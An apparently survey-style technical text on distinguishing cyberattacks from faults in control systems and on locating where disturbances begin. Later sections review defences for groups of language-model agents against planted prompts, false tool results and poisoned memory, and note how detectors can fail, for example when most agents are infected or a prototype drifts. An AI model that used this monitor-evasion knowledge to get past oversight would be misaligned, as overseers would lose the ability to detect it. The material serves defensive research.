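Roy and Dey add that an attacker can imitate a fault by choosing α = B†Ef, where B† is the generalised inverse of B. This gives the attack closest to the fault, but the two may still differ. In their example, imitating a fault at (2, 5) gives η = (3.7, 2.5), and M is −2.5, which correctly indicates an attack. An attacker can imitate a fault perfectly only if the commands can also produce the fault's direction.

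This condition holds in the chain when a faulty valve and an attacker both act on unit 1, because the two disturbances enter at the same place and M is therefore zero. If the attacker can reach only unit 1 and the fault acts directly on unit 2, it is possible to tell them apart from the measurements. The method therefore identifies where a disturbance enters, which reveals intent only if attacks and faults enter at different places. An attacker who can disturb every state variable independently can copy any fault.

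### Combining network traffic with physical readings

If the physical readings cannot show whether a disturbance is an attack or a fault, the computers that control the plant may provide evidence. *CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) monitors both the readings and the computers, and compares the combined pattern of abnormalities with known *event signatures*.

The system learns from normal data, then forecasts each physical reading and each network traffic feature separately. It averages the forecast errors over the last ten seconds and flags a reading or feature when this average exceeds 1.5 times the largest average in a normal test period. The flag records whether the value is too high or too low, and whether data are missing or frozen. An operator or a program then looks for a matching signature.

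| Physical readings | Network traffic | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| One tank too full or too empty | Normal | Leak or failure at that tank |
| Linked tanks abnormal together | Normal | Failed pump or valve, or a leak, between them |
| Normal | One controller in contact with an unknown device | Scan for weaknesses |
| Normal, or tanks too full or too empty | Two connected controllers abnormal, both in contact with an unknown device | Attacker relaying and possibly changing their messages |
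| Data missing or frozen | A device in contact with an unknown one, and its usual contacts also abnormal | Denial-of-service attack on that device |

Müller and colleagues tested this on a laboratory water system with four controllers and eight tanks, which fill and empty in a repeating cycle. They trained the models on 57 minutes of normal operation. Three test scenarios contained eight attacks on messages between devices (man-in-the-middle attacks), five denial-of-service attacks, seven scans, three leaks and six breakdowns of sensors or pumps.

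Müller and colleagues matched the signatures by hand and report that they identified every type of attack and fault. In the first scenario, network flags appeared before each of the five message attacks affected the tanks, which could give an operator time to act. In one of them, the attacker falsified the levels that two controllers exchanged, so a pump failed to start. Tank 7 became too full and tank 8 too empty, while both controllers' traffic showed contact with an unknown device.

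Two of the faults in that scenario began while earlier attacks were still disturbing tanks 7 and 8. Tanks 2 and 3 then became abnormal too. Müller and colleagues found no plausible way for the attacks to have affected those two tanks, so they attributed the abnormalities there to a separate fault. This reasoning depends on knowing every route by which a disturbance can spread. It would be harder in a plant with more connections, or if the fault had affected the same tanks as the attack.

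The flags also lasted longer than the events, because the plant takes time to recover and because the detector averages the last ten forecast errors, one per second. Suppose the error is 2 during an attack and 0 afterwards, and the threshold is 0.3. Eight seconds after the attack ends, two of the last ten errors are still 2, so the average is 0.4 and the flag remains. It clears one second later, when the average falls to 0.2.

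Abnormal observations also become inputs to later forecasts, so the model can flag the return to normal, as the electricity demand predictor did after a surge. The network models use the previous 300 seconds, so abnormal traffic can affect their forecasts for up to five minutes after it ends. During this time, the direction of a flag is unreliable, and a new fault may seem to coincide with an attack that has already ended.

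Müller and colleagues suggest replacing observations with the model's own forecasts while a flag is active. This would keep the attack out of the inputs, but if normal behaviour had really changed, the model might go on predicting the old pattern and never clear the flag.

Müller and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates, because some events in the data set were mislabelled and others had no label. For example, the labels list a flow sensor as a victim of one attack, although it does not communicate with the other supposed victim. The flags instead pointed to a different sensor that does communicate with that victim. Three tanks also behaved unusually throughout the third scenario, which the researchers interpreted as a physical failure. The labels do not confirm this, and someone may have changed the process deliberately.

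The signatures also depend on how the attacker gains access. All the attacks came from an extra computer on the network, so contact with an unknown device was a strong clue. An attacker who took over an authorised workstation might leave no such trace, and the rules could classify the disturbance as a physical failure. A technician who connects a new laptop to repair a faulty pump could also produce the signature of an attack. Müller and colleagues suggest adding maintenance schedules to the data, which could prevent this second error.

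### Following a measurement through the software

Attackers can also change data inside the control software, where neither physical readings nor network traffic will show the change directly. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, proposed a way to check for this in programs that manage solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. It works as follows:

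1. An analyst takes the abnormal measurement from an incident report and finds the program variables that hold it.
2. An algorithm follows the data backwards to where they enter the program and forwards to where the program sends a command. This gives a graph of which values depend on which.
3. A second algorithm removes less important steps. In the first test case, this reduced the graph from 57 nodes to 41.
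4. The analyst uses the recorded sequence of events to choose the relevant path through the graph.
5. The method compares three records of the same measurement, from the field device, the network packet and the program's log. It also checks whether the value is rare in a histogram of normal values.
6. At each later step in the program, the method checks whether any deviation is what the earlier values would lead one to expect.
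7. The analyst decides on the most likely cause.

Step 6 applies a conditional baseline to software. If an unusual measurement enters the program, the values calculated from it should be unusual too. An unusual result from normal inputs suggests that someone has altered the program's memory.

Ahsan and colleagues applied the method to a public energy management program, using five sets of synthetic events.

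| True cause | Records of the incoming measurement | Later values in the program | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | All agree on an abnormal value | As expected | Fault |
| False data on the network | 1,156,740 in the field, 1,430,308 in the packet and log | As expected | False data attack |
| Altered program memory | Normal values | Unexpected reactive power | Altered memory |
| Altered program memory | All agree on a somewhat unusual value | Unexpected active power | Altered memory |
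| Fault, plus a packet changed by an attacker | 1,972,302 in the field, 1,896,739 in the packet and log | As expected | False data attack |

Ahsan and colleagues count the first four conclusions as correct and the last as wrong. They report no accuracy figure, and four out of five can't be used as one, because they designed the fifth case to mislead the method. They plan to build a larger benchmark with an industry partner. The method still needs an analyst's judgement in steps 4 and 7.

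The first conclusion is also weak because the method diagnoses a fault mainly by finding no sign of tampering. An attacker with a stolen password could send a valid command that takes unit 1 to 14. The field device, the packet and the log would all correctly show 14, and the program's later calculations would follow from that value, just as they would in a fault. The operator would have to find out who sent the command and whether anyone had authorised it.

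### If the attacker can change the logs

In the fifth case, the attacker changed one value in one packet by less than 4%, and the analyst reached the wrong conclusion. Comparing the three records helps most when an attacker can change only one of them, because an attacker who can change all three consistently can remove the mismatch.

Ahsan and colleagues consider accidental problems with the records. Missing program entries are often recoverable because the method can examine other steps, but missing field or network records can affect the diagnosis. Small clock errors should matter little because the method uses only the order of events. An attacker, however, can choose which entries to delete and will prefer those that matter most.

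Attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 show that such tampering is a realistic concern. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers damaged controller firmware and deleted system files at substations linked to renewable energy. CERT Polska (2026), a national incident-response team, reports that an investigation of a second heat and power plant took more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* includes a section on how the attackers hid evidence of their activity.

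Such tampering weakens the evidence in the login example. Without deletion, the suspicious login appears in the log in 50% of attacks and 1% of surges. If attackers delete the entry four times out of five, it appears in only 10% of attacks. The table gives the probability of an attack in each case, assuming a prior probability of 1%.

| | Login in the log | No login in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers never delete it | 34% | 0.5% |
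| Attackers delete it four times out of five | 9% | 0.9% |

If attackers can delete log entries, a clean log hardly changes the original 1%, so it is poor evidence that the disturbance is a genuine fault. Attackers can also plant false entries to make a fault look like an attack, so a suspicious entry is weaker evidence too. An operator can reduce both problems by sending copies of the logs to a separate system that the plant's computers can add to but not edit. The copies will still be wrong if the attacker falsifies an entry before it is sent.

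A crude deletion may itself be evidence of an attack, because wiped firmware on several controllers is hard to explain as ordinary wear. This is true even if the deletion destroys the record of what the attackers did before.

### If there is more than one cause

Methods that choose between "fault" and "attack" can fail when both are present. In Roy and Dey's example, a fault and an attack, each of size 1, add up to η = (5, 7). This lies 3.05 from the attack line and 2.04 from the fault line, so M is 1.01 and the verdict is a fault. The operator would miss the attack. If B and E are known, both causes can be recovered from the estimate, because (5, 7) can be written in only one way as a multiple of (3, 2) plus a multiple of (2, 5).

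The fifth case of Ahsan and colleagues raises the same difficulty. The verdict was a false data attack, which they call wrong because the true cause was a fault. But an attacker had changed a packet, so the verdict was incomplete. A method that allowed two causes could have reported both.

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes two detectors that can report a fault and an attack together. One is beside the controller and checks whether the readings the controller receives match the commands it has sent. The other is at the plant and checks whether the commands that arrive match what the controller should have sent, given the real readings. The table shows which detectors raised alarms in a simulation of a drone.

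| Event | Controller-side detector | Plant-side detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Alarm | No alarm |
| Covert attack | No alarm | Alarm |
| Fault and covert attack | Alarm | Alarm |
| Replay attack | No alarm | Alarm |
| Fault and replay attack | No alarm | Alarm |

In the covert attack, the attacker changed the commands and falsified the readings to hide the effect. The controller-side detector found nothing unusual, but the plant-side detector flagged the altered commands. In the replay attack, the old readings also hid the fault from the controller. An operator who saw only the plant-side alarm could stop the attack and still leave a fault unrepaired.

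The rule can also report a fault that does not exist. If an attacker falsifies a reading without trying to hide it, the controller-side detector flags the odd reading and the plant-side detector flags the wrong command that results. Under the rule, two alarms mean both a fault and an attack, although there is only an attack. The method also assumes that the plant-side detector receives unaltered readings and has the controller's target, which must be zero or follow a fixed pattern.

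In *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues aimed to produce separate signals for attacks on actuators, attacks on sensors, and faults in either. Their design uses filters at the plant and in the control room, which share estimates over a network link. It allows for an attacker who knows all the filters' settings and can tamper with part of the link, but it assumes that the attacker cannot access all of the link's channels. This assumption is weaker than requiring a fully secure link, but an operator still has to justify it.

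An attack can also cause a genuine fault. If an attacker runs a pump too fast until it breaks, an inspection will correctly find a broken pump. The operator then still needs to find out whether someone caused the damage, because finding a fault doesn't rule out an attack.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

An operator who mistakes an attack for a fault may repair the damage and leave the attacker in place. This happened at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi petrochemical plant, where attackers used malware called Triton against the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. In June 2017, one of these controllers shut down part of the plant. E&E News reports that specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

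According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, Schneider attributed the first shutdown to a mechanical failure, which gave the attackers another two months in the network, where they ran programs several times. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how a second shutdown in August, after a check on the controller's code failed, led investigators to the malware. The attackers had been trying to disable the plant's protection against dangerous conditions, so the mistake could have had much worse consequences.

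The opposite mistake is to treat a fault as an attack. Staff may disconnect working computers and search for an intruder while a leak continues or a broken valve gets worse. They may also needlessly stop production or customers' heating. An attacker who can plant evidence, as in the fifth case of Ahsan and colleagues, could provoke this response to delay a repair.

The operator should therefore weigh the probability of an attack against the costs of the two mistakes. If L is the loss from treating an attack as a fault and K the loss from treating a fault as an attack, the operator expects to lose less by responding to an attack when

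P(attack) > K / (K + L)

If missing an attack does ten times as much harm as responding to one that isn't happening, the operator should respond to an attack when its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. With only the readings from the chain, the probability is 1%, and the operator should treat the rise as genuine. With the suspicious login it is 34%, and the operator should respond to an attack, even though a surge is still more likely. If attackers often delete the login entry, finding it raises the probability to only about 9%, and the two responses have almost the same expected harm.

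This calculation applies when an operator must choose between responses, such as restarting a controller or keeping it disconnected for examination. Many responses can be combined, such as repairing a valve and checking who has logged in. Copying the logs and the controller's program before a restart takes little effort and preserves evidence that the restart might destroy, so it can be worthwhile even when the probability of an attack is only 1%.

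## Tracing a disturbance to where it began

Finding the component where a disturbance began doesn't explain why it began there. The component may be broken or under attack, or it may be working properly on false information. If a false level reading keeps a pump running, the pump is the first machine to behave wrongly, but replacing it wouldn't fix the problem. The search for the origin therefore has to include the readings and commands that each component receives.

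### Four ways to look for the origin

The simplest method is to inspect the component that raised the first alarm. This works only if the sensors report faster than the disturbance spreads. Suppose a disturbance takes 30 seconds to pass from unit 1 to unit 2, but unit 1's sensor reports 90 seconds late and unit 2's reports at once. Unit 2 raises an alarm after 30 seconds and unit 1 after 90. An operator who knows the delays can subtract them. Feedback is harder to correct for, because the order of changes in a loop can become misleading within a few intervals.

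Residuals from a conditional baseline that uses upstream readings can also point to the origin. This requires accurate inputs and a model that includes every link, because a unit disturbed through a missing link looks like an origin. Suppose a bypass pipe opens when unit 1 passes 13 and raises unit 3 by 1. Unit 1 hardly ever passes 13 in normal data, so the model has not learned about the pipe. When an attacker forces unit 1 to 14, unit 3 is 5 standard deviations above its prediction and looks like a second origin.

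A dependency graph records which components influence which. The operator marks the components that raised alarms and looks for a component upstream of all of them. If a pump feeds two tanks and both overflow, the operator would suspect the pump. But an attacker could have tampered with each tank separately, so the operator should check whether the pump's own readings are abnormal. In a feedback loop, every component is upstream of every other, so the graph can't rule any of them out.

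An operator can find where a disturbance began in a loop by holding one component at its normal value, or disconnecting it, and watching which others recover. For the earlier loop, where an attacker kept pushing unit 2 up by 2, the table shows how far above normal each unit settles when the operator holds one of them at its normal value.

| Unit held at normal | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
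| None | 3.75 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only holding unit 2 clears the whole loop. If the attacker manipulated two units, holding any one unit would not clear it, and the operator would have to test pairs. A plant with 20 components has 190 pairs. Each test interrupts production and takes as long as the plant needs to settle. Testing can also do harm. In one test in Murimi's traffic simulation, cutting off suspected junctions made traffic worse.

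### Ranking variables without knowing the direction of influence

Data from a plant with feedback and unmeasured parts often do not reveal which variable drives which. *From Graphs to Gradients* therefore uses an *undirected* graph, which records only that two variables depend on each other. The method gives every combination of readings x an *energy*, which is low for normal combinations:

E(x) = sum over linked pairs of φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + sum over variables of φᵢ(xᵢ)

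The pair terms measure how badly two linked readings fit together, and the single terms measure how unusual each reading is by itself. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where β sets how sharply probability falls as energy rises. After an alarm, the method works in three phases:

1. For each variable, compute how fast the energy changes with the reading, |∂E/∂xᵢ|. For a pump or valve that is either on or off, take the difference in energy between the two states.
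2. Fix each variable in turn, draw random samples of all the others, and compute the *free energy*. This is the average energy minus 1/β times the entropy, which measures how much the other variables still vary. It reflects the variable's influence over many possible states of the plant.
3. Rank the variables by one of these measures and compute second derivatives for the top few. These show how stable each variable's influence is and how far it depends on a neighbour's value.

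For the chain, the energy can be half the sum of the squared residuals, each measured in standard deviations. The table lists the first-phase scores for four attacks.

| Attack | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 forced to 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 forced to 11.2 | 64 | 80 | 0 |
| Unit 2's reading falsified to 11.2 | 64 | 100 | 40 |
| Unit 1's reading falsified to 12 | 34 | 40 | 0 |

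The manipulated unit ranks first in the first three cases, including the case where an attacker forces unit 2, which defeated the detector that predicts each unit from the other two. In the last case, unit 2 ranks first by a small margin. If we measure each reading in its own marginal standard deviations, the scores in that row become 34 and 33, and unit 1 ranks first. The ranking can therefore depend on how the readings are scaled, so the operator should put them all on a common scale.

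The paper's main case comes from the SWaT water treatment testbed. An attacker freezes the level reading of the first tank at a low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve shut until the tank overflows. According to the paper, the attributions match this causal chain, but it gives no scores for the sensor, pump or valve. The graph is undirected, so the direction of the chain comes from knowledge of the control logic and the timing.

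This case is hard because the controller should run the pump and close the valve when a tank is nearly empty, so the tank level, pump state and valve state look normal together at any single moment. The evidence must come from other measurements or from how long the state lasts, but the method does not yet model time.

The tests compared the energy method only with GNNExplainer, which searches for the parts of a graph that most influenced a neural network's prediction. As the tests included more SWaT variables, the precision of the energy method's first choice rose from a low level to 100%, while GNNExplainer's stayed near zero. With more than about 40 variables, the energy method also had higher precision for its top two and top three choices. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures the quality of the whole ranking, fell for both methods as variables were added, but less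 for the energy method.

The paper's perfect first-choice result is not comparable with the 39% that the best detector achieved in the tests by Fung and colleagues. The paper takes its correct answers from labels of the sensors and actuators "affected" in each attack, which may include components that the attacker never touched. GNNExplainer is also a weak baseline because it explains a network's prediction, which may rest on correlations unrelated to the cause. A comparison with a simple ranking of residuals would be more informative.

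### Detectors for groups of language-model agents

In a group of language-model agents, a disturbance spreads as text. Each agent answers a question, reads its neighbours' answers, then answers again. An attacker can plant misleading text in one agent's instructions, memory or tools, and that agent may then persuade honest agents. A persuaded agent gives the same wrong answer as the compromised one, so the answer alone is not enough to locate where the error began.

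*G-Safeguard* (2025) trains a detector on labelled attacks. The detector uses a graph neural network, which combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours. It cuts the links of the agents it suspects. The tests covered groups arranged as chains, trees, stars and random graphs, and the detector also worked on larger groups without retraining.

Because labelled attacks are scarce, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train only on conversations between normal agents. Their detector turns each agent's response into a vector x and combines it with the average vector of its neighbours and that of the whole group. To create artificial anomalies, it shifts some of the vectors in a random direction:

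x′ = x + α × (length of x) × (random direction)

Here α sets the size of the shift. A network learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far from them. Once the network is trained, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents in the group.

This kind of score depends on most agents being honest. Suppose seven of ten agents have adopted a wrong answer, and that similarity is 1 between agents who agree and 0.2 between those who don't. Each of the seven has an average similarity of 0.76, while each of the three honest agents has 0.44. The detector would rank the honest agents as the most abnormal, and cutting their links would remove the remaining opposition to the error.

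### Honest agents that pass the attack on

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category, *infected*, for agents that the attacker does not control and that resisted the attack at first but later gave in. In one experiment, the attackers acted for only a single round. When the defence dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it also dealt with infected agents. Removing the origin was not enough, because the infected agents kept spreading the error. This also makes disconnecting a suspected source a less reliable test, since an operator who disconnects the true source and sees no recovery may wrongly clear it.

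Infected agents can also help to locate the source, since each must have received the error from someone. INFA-Guard estimates two probabilities for every agent, one that it is an attacker and one that it is infected. During training, it adds a penalty for infections with no plausible source nearby:

P(infected) × (1 − highest P(attacker) among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P(infected) among neighbours)²

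If an agent has a 90% probability of infection, and the highest probabilities among its neighbours are 10% for an attacker and 20% for an infection, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.9² × 0.8² = 0.47. Raising the attacker probability to 90% reduces the penalty to 0.006. In operation, INFA-Guard applies the same idea to an isolated infection, and either reclassifies the agent as normal or marks a neighbour as suspect. The method fails if the error travelled by a route missing from the graph, such as a shared file.

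INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of a normal agent and uses a language model to remove harmful content from the replies of infected agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after three rounds, with agents based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
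| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Misleading prompts, arithmetic | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| False tool results | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard's gains over G-Safeguard are largest for tool and memory attacks, the two kinds for which the earlier experiment showed that infected agents matter. But the two defences also treat suspected agents differently, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from recognising infection. It also measures the harm the defences failed to prevent, which gives little indication of how often INFA-Guard correctly distinguished attackers from infected agents.

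### Detecting compromised agents from their activations

An attack may use text that looks harmless. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, therefore monitor the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing a response. Their system, AcMAS, takes the vector h of activations from the model's last layer at the last word fragment of each response. It scales every vector to length 1 and averages the vectors from normal runs to get a *prototype* μ. An agent's score is

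δ = 1 − cosine similarity between h and μ

The default threshold is 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. An agent whose vector lies 20 degrees from the prototype scores 0.06 and passes, while one at 30 degrees scores 0.13 and raises an alarm.

If the agents work in rounds, AcMAS scores all of them in each round and updates the prototype from those that passed in the previous one:

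new μ = 0.7 × old μ + 0.3 × average vector of the agents that passed

In one test, switching off the update reduced F1 from 0.95 to 0.87. If agents work at irregular times, there are no rounds to average over, so the prototype stays fixed.

AcMAS corrects an agent that triggers an alarm instead of isolating it. It moves the agent's activations towards the prototype, further for higher scores, and has the model produce the response again. Xu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three agents that must find the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings*. An attacker has planted a false birthplace in the second agent's memory. Isolating that agent stops the error but leaves the third without the information it needs, whereas correcting it lets the group reach the right answer. The planted memory remains after the correction, so someone still has to find it.

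The table averages results over five tests with prompt, tool and memory attacks. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the group finished, whether or not the answer was right. Without a defence, 88% of attacks succeeded.

| Detector | Learns from | AUC, in rounds | AUC, irregular | False alarm rate, in rounds | False alarm rate, irregular | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished |
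|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | 0.92 | 0.65 | 23% | 48% | 13% | 83% |
| BlindGuard | Normal agents | 0.80 | 0.52 | 33% | 55% | 22% | 78% |
| AcMAS | Normal agents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 5% | 6% | 3% | 98% |

The detector trained on labelled attacks did better than the other detector that reads text, but both performed much worse when the agents stopped working in rounds. Xu and colleagues claim that AcMAS improves F1 by 0.55 over earlier methods for irregular work. That figure seems to compare AcMAS with the average of the other two detectors. The improvement over G-Safeguard alone is about 0.50.

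AcMAS learns its prototype from normal runs, but Xu and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose the threshold. An operator without such examples might choose a worse threshold. At a false alarm rate of 5%, eight agents working for three rounds would produce about one false alarm per task. These false alarms matter less than they would with isolation, since each usually leads to one extra response.

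A harmless change of task is a greater problem. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from common-sense questions and then gave the agents tasks that required tools, AcMAS flagged every normal agent. The false alarm rate was still 100% after they added 100 normal examples of the new task to the original 100, and fell to 7% with 300. They suggest replacing the old prototype with a new one, which they say takes only 50 to 100 examples. But the operator first has to recognise that the task has changed and that the group is not under attack.

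Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift the prototype gradually. As a defence, they suggest updating it only from agents classified as normal, but AcMAS already does this when agents work in rounds. The same rule did not stop the attacker in the earlier example of a drifting mean.

The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely give their customers. The defence in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) uses only the agents' chat histories and image albums. It addresses an attack in which agents pass one another an image that makes them misbehave.

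AcMAS does not identify which agent was compromised first. Xu and colleagues report that an agent's activations drift after it reads a compromised agent's message, so an infected agent can also raise an alarm. To find the origin, an operator would also need the order of the alarms or a record of each message's sender and recipient.

### Combining weak alarms across linked identities

An intruder in a company's network may leave only faint traces in each system, such as an unusual login, an unfamiliar program on a laptop and a large database query. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests whether linking such traces makes alarms more precise. The simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which record about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them.

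The system keeps a risk r for each person, device or service. When a detector produces a signal, the system first discounts the signal's score s by the number of times a day, f, that its rule fires, and then updates the risk:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. An identity's risk halves every six hours, and an alarm requires a risk of at least 0.7. The version with links also passes 40% of each signal's weight to the identity's neighbours. Suppose an employee's account and laptop each produce a signal with a weight of 0.65, which is too low to raise an alarm on its own. With the link, the laptop's signal adds a weight of 0.26 to the account, whose risk becomes 1 − 0.35 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.74, enough to raise an alarm.

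The table gives the results over ten simulated runs. "Tuned" means the system has learned to ignore rules that keep firing on the same identity's harmless activity. The last column gives the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day.

| Method | False alarms per day | Attacks found | Found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
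| Links, with no discount for frequent rules | 688 | 76% | 18% |
| Discounted signals, no passing of risk | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned and discounted, no passing of risk | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned and discounted, with links | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Most of the gain in precision comes from discounting frequent signals and tuning the rules. Without the discount, the links increase false alarms because they pass on noise as well as evidence. To measure what the links add, Canale stopped passing risk along them but kept the same signals and the same limit of ten false alarms. The share of attacks found fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 66% to 63% for attacks within one layer.

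These links improve detection but make it harder to find where an attack began. An attack raises the risk of every identity it touches, and the graph has no causal direction to show which came first. The full system that Canale recommends opened 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for a version without links. He suggests merging connected alarms into one incident, but did not test this. Heavily connected identities would spread risk almost everywhere, so the system passes no risk through those with more than 150 neighbours. Missing links also cause errors, and false alarms rose by 64% without the list that connects people to their devices.

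The simulation favours the method, since every system keeps logs and the identity records are normally complete. It contains about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would see. The share of attacks found by the tuned system with links fell from 97% to 30% on ten attack types written after the rules had been tuned. Only one alarm from any of Canale's systems found the simulated intruders in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a limit of 100 false alarms a day. That test had only one kind of log and no identity records.

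### Acting safely without naming the compromised agents

A team that cannot identify its compromised agents may still be able to choose plans that limit the harm they can do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team whose central controller announces an action for every agent. A hidden group of compromised agents sees the plan and can replace its own actions. The controller sees the reward and the resulting state, but never learns which agents deviated or what they did.

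Suppose one policy earns 10 if every agent complies and 2 if the compromised agents do as much damage as they can, while another earns 6 in the first case and 5 in the second. The second policy is safer, and the controller can learn to prefer it from the outcomes alone. Sun and Wang call a policy's worst-case return its *security value*, which is 2 for the first policy and 5 for the second. *Security regret* is the total amount by which the security values of the chosen policies fall short of the best one, so it grows by 3 each time the controller chooses the first policy.

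For K episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible joint actions, they prove that, apart from a constant and logarithmic factors,

expected security regret ≤ H² × S × √(A × K) + expected response gap

The first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss it allows per episode shrinks towards zero. The *response gap* is the difference between what the policies earned on average under the actual attack and what they would have earned under the worst attack. The gap is zero if the attackers always use the worst attack.

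An attacker who holds back can make the response gap large, and no learning method can prevent this. Suppose the controller must choose between plans X and Y, and agent 2 is compromised but always behaves harmlessly, so both plans earn 1 every time. Agent 2 could have reduced only one of the plans to 0, but the controller sees the same results whether that plan is X or Y, so it can only guess. In at least one of these two cases, it will choose the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average. Sun and Wang's proof also covers a controller that knows which agent is compromised, so identifying the agent would not help unless the team could then replace it or do without it.

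The guarantee assumes that the same agents remain compromised throughout, that one controller plans for the whole team, and that states and rewards are visible and truthful. A false sensor reading would break the last assumption. The method must also solve a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly in each episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that a computer can do this in a reasonable time.

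The bound's constants are also large. With two agents, two actions per agent, three states and five steps per episode, the first term stays above the greatest possible loss for about 1.6 billion episodes. The method may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the paper includes no experiments to test this.
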